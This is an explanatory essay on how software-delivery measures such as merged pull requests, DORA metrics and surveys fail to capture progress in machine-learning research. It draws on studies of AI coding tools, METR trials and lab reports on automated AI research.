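# Where the software engineering analogy fails for measuring machine learning research productivity

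## How software delivery and machine learning research are measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Researchers try to build better versions of these programs, which are called models, by finding new designs, better training data and cheaper training methods. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to help with this research, and both their managers and outsiders want to know how much this speeds up the work. The answers usually use measures from software engineering, such as lines of code, merged changes, completed tasks and hours saved.

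Those units suit feature delivery well, which is software work that ends when a team has built, tested and released a described behaviour. Much of machine learning research is exploratory, so nobody knows the result, and often not even the best next step, until someone has run experiments. The software engineering analogy is the assumption that a measure made for feature delivery is also useful for measuring exploratory research. Whether that is true depends on what each process produces that people can count.

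### From a request to a released feature

Suppose customers of an accounting application ask for a button that exports their invoices as a spreadsheet. A product manager records the request in a ticket that specifies which columns the button exports, which dates it covers, and what happens when there are no invoices. An engineer writes the code and saves each step as a commit in a version control system, which keeps every past state of the code. When the code seems complete, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the product's main code. A colleague reviews it, automated tests run, and someone merges it. The next deployment brings the button to customers, and the team closes the ticket. If the new code then crashes the application, the team rolls it back and logs an incident.

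Nearly every step in building a software feature such as an export button leaves a dated record. The decision that the button is worth building leaves the least record, but the product manager has already made it by the time the engineer starts. The team can also tell when it has finished by checking the button against its description.

The usual software measures come from these records. Code volume is the number of lines added, and merged changes are the number of pull requests that reached the main code. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines change lead time as the time between a commit and the moment the change runs in production. DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform, groups this with deployment frequency and recovery time under throughput, the number of changes a team delivers in a period. It also uses two measures of how often deployments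 go wrong. Self-reported time saved comes from surveys that ask engineers how long their work would have taken without AI. Some analysts mix these types. The research organisation Epoch AI had language models estimate how many hours each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours of work on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

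### From a hypothesis to a training recipe

Research teams seldom publish the path an idea takes. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an exception. It documents how a small team at the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

While training SmolLM2, the SmolLM3 team had struggled to extend the context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The team hypothesized that the cause was the positional encoding, the signal that marks where each piece of text stands in the sequence. It considered leaving out some of this encoding in SmolLM3, which might help.

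The next step is a small-scale experiment. In its standard test, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (fragments of words), which took about a day and a half on a machine with eight H100 chips, or roughly 300 chip-hours. The test model differed from an unaltered baseline in only one respect, so that any difference in results had one possible source. The researchers compared scores on short benchmarks as well as the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. They needed both because a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more capable. Training on Wikipedia, for example, gives a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages because the text is easier to predict.

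Strictly, an ablation is an experiment that removes one component to see its effect. Hugging Face uses the word more loosely, for any test that changes one thing. If a change passes, the team adds it to the baseline and tests the next change against the new baseline. If the budget allows, a team can also go back and remove the accepted changes one at a time. Teams take this care because components interact, so a change that helped on its own may do nothing when combined with others.

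The next step is a larger test, which for SmolLM3 meant training the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. In the team's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can be confidently ruled out for the large model, but a change that helps still has to be checked over a longer run. The team adopted a change only after tests showed that it improved the abilities they cared about, or brought another benefit, such as lower memory use, without too much harm to performance. The reduced positional encoding went into the final recipe, which the team ran on 11 trillion tokens with 384 chips for about 30 days. Despite the earlier tests, the team had to restart the run after 1 trillion tokens because of a problem that had not shown up before.

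This process also produces plenty to count. The team ran over 100 ablations, and ablations and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, against 276,480 for the main run. Every stage produced commits, job logs and benchmark scores. But an experiment in a setup like this one can consist of a few altered lines in a configuration file, so the volume of code is a poor measure of the size of the idea. A completed ablation may show that the idea was wrong, whereas a merged export button does what its ticket specified.

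The least recorded parts of a research project are choosing the hypothesis at the start and interpreting the result at the end. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers about their daily work and found it more iterative than linear. A bug or an odd result in the middle of an experiment sends the researcher back to form a new hypothesis about its cause, and sometimes changes the original question. Six of the eight stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, though these seemed to take little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging took a great deal. The interviews predate the coding agents of 2026, so the time shares have probably shifted. But software tools record the coding in detail and almost nothing about the choice of hypothesis that directed it, and there is no obvious reason for that mismatch to go away.

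Harvey writes that DORA's measures also serve teams "building large language models". This is reasonable for delivery, since such a team also has to move changes into production without breaking things. But change lead time starts at the commit. The export button's ticket records most of what mattered before then. In the positional encoding work, the diagnosis of what had gone wrong with SmolLM2 came before any code, so change lead time leaves it out.

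### Coding speedup, researcher uplift and pace of progress

When a developer says that AI has made its research "twice as fast", the phrase can refer to at least three quantities. Coding speedup is how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful output a researcher produces in total with AI than without it, counting coding and all other work. Pace of progress is how fast a developer's models improve, which depends on labour, computing power (compute) and ideas.

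A hypothetical team shows how much they can differ. Its ten researchers spend half their time coding and together run 40 small experiments a quarter, or about three a week. Kwa (2026) uses the same coding share in a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. He chose it because it is roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, though he is quite unsure of it.

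Now give the team AI tools that multiply its code per hour of coding by eight, which is also the factor by which, according to Anthropic, merged code per contributor has grown there. In the simplest of Kwa's models, researcher uplift is the coding factor raised to the power of coding's share of the time:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This assumes that AI gives no help outside coding and that the new code is as good as the old. To get from there to the pace of progress, Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour enters with an exponent of 0.55 and compute with 0.45. If compute stays the same, the result is

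2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

In Kwa's model, one team in one quarter has a coding speedup of 8, a researcher uplift of 2.8 and a pace of progress 1.8 times what it would have been without AI. Each of these numbers accurately describes "the effect of AI". Kwa presents the modelling as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Different exponents would widen or narrow the gaps between the three numbers.

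Models can also improve more quickly without any coding speedup. By the same formula, a developer that triples its compute raises its effective research input by a factor of about 1.6 (3 to the power 0.45). None of these figures determines how many experiments the ten researchers now run. If their chips were already busy around the clock, the count could stay at 40 while each experiment became better prepared.

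Workers themselves seem to notice a gap of this sort. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how AI had changed the speed of their tasks and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected such a difference because people take on tasks they would have skipped if AI had not made them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that hardly needs one. Neither answer corresponds exactly to the three quantities above (METR's "speed" covers all tasks, not only coding), but value is close to researcher uplift. These figures are uncertain because the respondents were a convenience sample, only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR could not use the survey to check whether their answers were accurate.

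*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in proposing 14 metrics for companies and governments to follow. It separates the extent of automation, meaning how much of the research and development (R&D) AI carries out, from AI progress, meaning how fast capabilities and safety improve. Several of the metrics concern only the extent of automation, such as how researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to compute. Others concern progress directly, such as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. In principle, a developer could have AI write all of its code and still progress little faster, because it would wait just as long for its next good idea.

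Chan and colleagues also remark that current evaluations of AI on R&D work mostly cover tasks related to software engineering, and they call for new evaluations of generating and selecting research ideas. Benchmarks, like code counts, therefore mostly measure software engineering. If an AI developer's scores on coding benchmarks and its volume of merged code rise together, both measure much the same part of the work, so one should not count as independent confirmation of the other that research has sped up.

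### Why developers and regulators want these figures

Most of the public interest is in the pace of progress, the hardest of the three quantities to observe. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score is a good measure in principle. But Chan and colleagues point out that a precise estimate may require a company to train extra models it will never use, and that the figure does not separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. Controlled trials that randomly assign who may use AI can isolate its effect, but they are very expensive. METR, which has run such trials, notes that they may become even more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

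Software figures avoid most of these problems. The repository already holds the counts, so reporting them takes little effort. A company can report them every week, while new flagship models come out much less often. The counts are also hard to dispute, because two people who count merged pull requests by the same rule will get the same total. This matters when a company reports to an agency that has reason to doubt it. Surveys are nearly as easy to run and can be as frequent. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of staff surveys as high, and METR recommends that AI companies run them. But survey results are much easier to dispute. In METR's study of early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average.

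Regulators have a further reason to want such measurements, because AI companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant rules. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, provide for reports on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess several sources of risk, including a model's capability to automate AI research. Developers still have considerable discretion over what they report. Delaney and colleagues suggest including, among much other evidence, the fraction of software engineering tasks that a model can solve in the company's own codebase and employee surveys of uplift. They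 admit that deciding how to count and weight the tasks is not trivial, but quarterly reports need measures that can change within a quarter, and few are available.

### The analogy as an argument

To read these figures as evidence about the pace of progress, one has to make an inference. Written out in full, it rests on five premises:

1. The goal is specified in advance.
2. Finished items are similar enough in value that one can count or average them.
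3. Failed work is waste.
4. One can hold the choice of what to work on fixed.
5. Labour is the limiting input.

The conclusion is that growth in finished work tracks growth in progress.

This argument is a reconstruction, and a company that publishes a figure for its merged code need not believe all of it. Kwa starts from such a figure and immediately says that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But a reader who concludes from the figure that progress has sped up is relying on something like these premises. In the conclusion, "tracks" means only that code and research rise and fall together in a fairly steady relation, which does not require them to grow by the same factor.

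For the export button, all five premises are close to true. The ticket fixes the goal. Over a few hundred tickets, the large and small ones roughly average out, and an abandoned attempt at the button gives customers nothing. The list of requests looks much the same whether or not the engineers use AI, at least for a while. People's time is the main constraint between request and release. That can remain true even after AI writes much of the code. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as its model Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

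If the team of ten's finished experiments rise from 40 a quarter to 80, treating that as a productivity gain relies on the same premises. The first is that the goal is fixed, since otherwise an experiment can finish on schedule without bringing the team nearer to anything. The second is that the additional 40 experiments count for as much as the original 40. The third is that a manager can count the changes that reached the training recipe as output and everything else as overhead. The fourth is that the researchers have not drifted towards experiments that AI makes easy to set up, much as METR's respondents may have drifted towards dashboards. The fifth is that the researchers' gain carries over to the models, which assumes that the extra experiments do not end up in a queue for chips.

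The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the values of finished items vary widely, a count may still track progress over several years but be useless for a single quarter. If compute is the limiting input, the count can accurately measure the researchers' output but not how much the models improve. Even if a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true. Merged code and model quality could rise together for another reason, such as a growing budget that pays for more engineers and more chips, but then the correlation would hold only as long as the budget kept growing.

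## Lessons from software measurement that hold for research

Some lessons from measuring software teams should hold for research teams even though the analogy fails, because they depend very little on the five premises. These lessons concern how people judge their own work and how work piles up between stages. The methods behind them usually need changes before they can be applied to research.

### People misjudge how much AI speeds them up

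*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers each worked on a large open-source project they had contributed to for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug reports and feature requests, which took about two hours each. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

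Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists one of 38%.

Because each task existed before it was randomly assigned, developers could not improve the result by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. On the tasks with AI, they produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a count of lines would have shown a large gain even though the work had become slower.

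The developers judged tasks reasonably well, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how those times compared with a version of the task they never carried out. A developer who has just fixed a bug with AI has not also fixed it by hand. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for speed.

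The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Others worked on something else while several agents (AI programs that carry out a task largely on their own) ran, so they found it hard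 to report the hours each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks, with some assumptions deliberately chosen to give high estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the speedup from recent models is material and that the trial method is now unreliable. METR is therefore considering shorter and better-paid experiments, tasks set by METR, and designs in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. It also plans to use questionnaires and records of real work.

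The lesson for research is that how fast people feel they work can differ from their measured speed. The evidence comes from only sixteen developers using old tools, so it doesn't justify subtracting 40 percentage points from every survey estimate. But researchers have less feedback than those developers had, because a researcher may need months to learn whether an idea helped, while a developer usually knows within hours whether a bug is gone. This is a reason to be cautious about staff estimates such as the fourfold output that The Next Web reports from a poll at Anthropic.

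A randomised trial can time research tasks with a clear end, such as reproducing a baseline or setting up an ablation, but discoveries are too infrequent to measure this way. Suppose our team of ten runs 40 experiments a quarter, and on average two of them lead to a change in the training recipe. If such changes arrive independently, chance alone will produce four or more in about one quarter out of seven, so a doubling in a single quarter would be weak evidence that productivity had risen. A trial of discovery would have to randomise researchers or teams, rather than tasks, for many months, and use judges who do not know which of them used AI. Few developers have enough comparable teams for that.

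### Tasks that people do only because AI makes them cheap

AI changed which tasks METR's participants submitted. Outside a trial, people also take on new tasks, like the needless dashboard in METR's survey example. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three measures of the gain from AI: how much faster AI makes the old mix of tasks, how much longer the new mix would take without AI, and how much more value the person produces. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the other two.

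In METR's example, an engineer has an eight-hour day. Before AI, writing a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. METR assumes that the value of the day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The engineer then does best with 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests before AI, and with 4 of each afterwards. The three gains are:

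- Old mix: 8 hours of work now takes 4.8 hours, a factor of 1.67.
- New mix: 8 hours of work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a factor of 3.
- Value: the square root rises from 1.79 to 4, a factor of 2.24.

An engineer who says "this would have taken me three days" is right about the time, but the value of the day's work has only slightly more than doubled.

The gap between time saved and value can be far wider. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show that it has no upper limit for what they call Cadillac tasks, which people almost never did before AI and now do in large numbers because they take much less time. One of them started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, reducing months of work to minutes. But he had built essentially no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him compared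 with the effort.

This reasoning requires that people know how much AI speeds up each task and what each task is worth. METR concedes that the order of the three figures can reverse when people misjudge the speedup, and its own trial suggests that they do. In exploratory research, the value of a task is also uncertain. If our team skipped an experiment because the code would have taken three weeks, that experiment may have been a Cadillac task or the most useful one on the list. Discounting everything new would discount the useful experiments along with the Cadillac tasks.

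A research team could note before each run whether it would have done the experiment without AI, and what other work it would have dropped to make room. Months later, it could check how often the experiments it would not have done without AI changed what the team did. Without such a record, hours saved are likely to overstate the gain. A trial like METR's understates the gain when participants withhold the tasks AI helps with most.

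### Activity grows more than finished output

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, to avoid a comparison with people who were already using AI in private. The study covers autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

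The table gives the level of each activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Activity | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. One reason is that before a release, someone has to review the changes, integrate them and decide that the product is ready, and AI helped less with this work than with writing code. More verbose code probably explains part of the very large increase in lines of code, but it cannot explain why commits grew more than releases.

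The 30% figure is less solid than those above it. It leaves out any effect of agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves. Among the other agents, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for the two rival products were close to zero. Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is small beside the effect of the AI tools on commits, but the tools were not assigned at random, so part of their measured effect may reflect when developers chose to adopt them.

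The drop continues after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or users have not found them.

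Merged pull requests lie in the middle of this chain, and their number can rise a lot. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. They consider even this estimate closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company set no limits on AI spending and many of its code repositories were new. They also stress that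 they did not measure what the additional code accomplished.

In research, the chain runs from runs started to runs finished, then to changes that pass a larger test, and finally to changes in the recipe of a released model. Many ablations can go into a single recipe, as they did at Hugging Face, so a developer that reports only the number of runs is reporting an early step in this chain.

To measure further downstream, a lab could adapt the method of the app store analysis by grouping experiments by the month they began, waiting a fixed time, and counting how many still influence the recipe. For some ideas, the wait would have to be much longer than three months. Since a rejected ablation can still be informative, the count would also need to include decisions that a result changed, as well as surviving code.

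### Faster coding moves the delay to the next stage

Suppose a change to a product takes ten hours, six to write and four to review and test. If AI makes the writing six times as fast, it takes one hour and the whole change takes five. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speedup from the share of time that each stage takes:

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/6) = 2

Suppose a software change takes ten hours, six of which are spent writing code. Writing the code six times faster cuts the total to five hours, a twofold speedup. The other four hours would remain even if writing took no time, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times.

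With the same numbers, Kwa's formula for researcher uplift gives a larger gain than Amdahl's law, 6^0.6 or about 2.9, and it has no ceiling. Amdahl's law assumes every change needs writing and review in fixed proportions, whereas Kwa's formula allows people to gain by doing more of whatever has become faster. Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in producing a result. It is 0 in Amdahl's law and 1 in Kwa's formula. Demirer and colleagues modelled the stages from code to release, fitted the model to their autocomplete figures, and obtained 0.25, which is much closer to Amdahl's law. In their fitted model, an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by a factor of only about 1.6. They call the model highly stylised, and they expect the limits to loosen as AI takes over later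 stages.

Code review is the clearest example of a lesson from software that holds for research. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than comparable ones without that label.

The company kept up mainly by handing review to AI as well. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they could have missed slower damage. Anthropic has also added an automated reviewer. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's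 own retrospective analysis, the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Handing one stage to AI can also add time to later stages that depend on it. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) describes a person who gives one task to AI and must then do a second task that requires knowing how the first was done. The person may have to spend so long reconstructing this that doing both tasks by hand would have been quicker.

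Research code shows the same pressure on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI research repositories from 224 organisations. Throughout the period studied, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation, the rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it later fell below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looks at popular open-source projects more generally and found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

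Weak review is arguably more dangerous in research than in a product. If a product's export button crashes, customers complain and engineers roll the change back. If an experiment accidentally includes test questions in its training data, it produces a good score and nobody complains. Research therefore has no close counterpart to the low rate of reversed changes that reassured He and colleagues. A team would have to repeat a random sample of its experiments to estimate how many of its results were wrong.

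Applying Amdahl's law to research also requires knowing how long each stage takes, including the time a job spends waiting for chips. Take an ablation with 12 hours of setup, 36 hours of training and 12 hours of analysis. Making the setup eight times as fast cuts the total from 60 hours to 49.5, a speedup of 1.2. But researchers run experiments side by side, and Owen's interviews showed that they often start over after a strange result, so the useful quantity is the time from asking a question to acting on the answer, including repeats. A team would also have to measure it again every few months, because each stage's share of the time changes when AI speeds up one stage.

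### A measure that becomes a target

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An engineer measured by merged pull requests can split one change into three, and AI makes this kind of padding easier than ever. The company that He and colleagues studied had publicly named merged pull requests as its target, so the researchers looked for signs of gaming in four ways.

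They first checked the timing. Pressure from a target should affect everyone soon after the announcement, but throughput hardly changed then. It rose when each developer began using AI and kept rising with use. Next they checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share of very small ones had fallen. The additional work was also not mainly routine, since features grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Finally, longer hours could explain at most a fifth of the gain.

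The larger pull requests are good evidence that the engineers did not simply split their work. They are weaker evidence against padding, because verbose AI code would also make pull requests larger. The researchers also could not tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. Still, the best-documented case of such a target shows little outright gaming, and the law is better read as a warning than as a prediction.

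The target was misleading in a different way. The company doubled its chosen metric while human review, which the metric didn't cover, became less thorough, and this could happen without anyone cheating.

Experiment counts would be easier to inflate than pull requests. A researcher can change the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, and count the repeat as a new experiment. Repeats require little besides compute, and they are often good practice, so an outsider could hardly object to them. A developer that starts counting because a regulator has asked for quarterly figures will have no counts from before there was a reason to inflate them.

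To apply these checks to research, an auditor would need a baseline from before the target was announced. The auditor could then see whether the increase began when a new tool was introduced or when the reporting rule took effect, and whether the typical experiment had become smaller. Sorting the experiments by type would be harder. He and colleagues could separate features from maintenance largely by the titles of the pull requests, but an auditor could seldom tell from the title of a training run whether it tested a new idea or repeated an old one. Someone outside the team would have to read a sample of experiments and judge whether each result could have changed what the team did next.

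## Known specifications and open research questions

The first premise of the analogy is that the goal is specified in advance. A specification here means a criterion that people set before work starts and use afterwards to determine whether the work succeeded. The export button's ticket is one example. A specification doesn't have to include a method for reaching the goal. An engineer who has to stop an application from crashing may not know what causes the crashes, but everyone will know when the crashes have stopped.

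The organisation theorist James March drew a related distinction in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), between refining and using what an organisation already knows (exploitation) and searching for new possibilities (exploration). March observed that exploitation usually brings returns soon and predictably, whereas the returns to exploration come later, are uncertain and are often negative. He feared that organisations which learn from their results would therefore drift towards exploitation, even when this harms them in the long run. A research team that judges itself by tasks finished per quarter risks the same drift.

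March's distinction between exploration and exploitation doesn't exactly match the distinction between work without a specification and work with one. A team can explore thousands of possible designs while checking each one against a fixed score. The specification matters more for measurement, because without one nobody can say whether a finished piece of work succeeded.

### Software rarely has a complete specification either

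Software engineers have long pointed out that real projects are very different from the export button. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks separated the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages and slow machines, from the essential difficulty of working out the interlocking concepts that make up the software. He thought the hardest single part was deciding precisely what to build, because clients usually don't know what they want until they have tried a version of it.

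In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the code relates to the world and why they built it as they did, which documents cannot fully capture. In one of his cases, a team set out to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The team had the source code, the documentation and advice from the compiler's developers, but it still proposed patches that ignored the existing design and would have ruined it, as the developers saw at once.

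The evidence from product testing is harder to rebut. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of a product to a random share of its users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Ronny Kohavi and colleagues reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, roughly another third made no clear difference, and the rest did harm. For heavily optimised products such as the search engine Bing, Kohavi later put the success rate at 10% to 20%. Teams had considered these ideas good enough to build, and the code worked.

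Software also involves open questions, so the useful comparison is how much uncertainty remains once the code is correct. The difficulties that Brooks and Naur describe mostly arise before that point. If the ticket for the export button omits whether cancelled invoices count, someone notices in review or a customer complains, and the team fixes it. After that, the team has little left to learn about whether the button works.

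Kohavi's results concern what happens after the code is correct. Critics of the analogy should concede that a product team that tests its ideas on users is already partway to research, and that merged changes are a poor measure of what it achieves. Machine learning research differs from this work in degree. Once the code is correct, the export button is almost certain to succeed, if success means satisfying the ticket. An average idea tested at Microsoft succeeds about 1 time in 3. For the hypothetical team of ten, the rate is 1 in 20, because its 40 experiments produce two changes to its training recipe.

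A product test also gives a more conclusive result, and gives it sooner, than a machine learning experiment. The company has agreed on the measure, the test runs on real users, and an answer often arrives within weeks. After a good result from a small training run, a research team still has to repeat the test at a larger scale, as with SmolLM3. For some research questions, nobody can estimate the chance of success because nobody has worked out what an answer would look like.

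### Laboratory tasks, from fixed criteria to open questions

Plenty of machine learning research has a fixed criterion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a clear example, a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3x over the starting code in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

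The task requires search because nobody knows in advance which rewrites will help. But each attempt is timed and checked within minutes, and the model can try again as often as its budget allows. The result shows how good Claude has become at this kind of search. It doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its large models 52 times faster, since engineers have usually already removed the easy inefficiencies from expensive training code.

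Monitoring a training run also has a fairly clear criterion, which is how accurately the monitor detects faults. Replication is similar when the original code and data are available. The benchmark CORE-Bench gives a model both and asks it to reproduce a paper's results. According to Anthropic, success rates on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Replicating a paper from its text alone is less clearly specified, because the researcher has to guess at details the paper left out, and a failure could mean that either the paper or the guess was wrong.

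When tuning against a fixed score, researchers know which number should go down and look for settings that lower it. They can tell from the score whether each attempt succeeded, but a lower score may not mean a more useful model.

Inventing a method is a specified task if someone has already built a way to score it, and an open one otherwise. Anthropic gave a group of agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

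Choosing a research direction is the task furthest from having a known specification. A team that decides to work on longer contexts instead of better training data cannot run a test that week to show whether it chose well.

Calling a task "open-ended" can obscure where it belongs in this range. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks its staff gave it in May 2026, as judged by another Claude model. In its example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, which Anthropic compares to two or three days of normal work. Claude had to find an unknown cause and choose its own method, but the criterion for success was very clear.

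### Success rates inside OpenAI

The best public figures on how AI agents do at real laboratory tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

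The rates vary widely by type of task. The table lists three that OpenAI highlights and two more that the Russian technology site iXBT took from the same report, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column gives one natural way to check the work, though OpenAI may have judged it differently.

| Task | Agents' success rate | A natural check |
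|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Did the agent catch the faults, without false alarms? |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Does the answer work when someone tries it? |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Did the right run start with the right settings? |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | Does a high score there reflect the intended ability? |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | Are the outputs right, and fast and cheap enough? |

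Agents had the lowest success rate on inference and serving code, which is engineering rather than exploratory work, so difficulty does not simply follow openness. This code runs finished models for users, and a team can write down beforehand most of what it must do. Launching a training run has an even clearer criterion for success, yet agents managed it only about a third of the time. One plausible reason is the one Naur gave for his compiler team. A large serving system has many parts that depend on each other for reasons nobody has written down, so an agent that can read all of the code may still not understand it.

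An environment for training or evaluation is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, so anyone who builds one is writing a specification for other people's work. The 29% rate suggests that agents are still much worse at building environments than at watching a run, though it doesn't separate design problems from coding problems.

For the broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected roughly the opposite. They all thought that automation over the next five years would centre on coding and debugging, and that analysing results would remain hard because it requires deep reasoning about new situations. They were right about monitoring, which they rated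 as easier to automate. The comparison on analysis may be unfair to them, since OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate and may keep the difficult interpretation for themselves.

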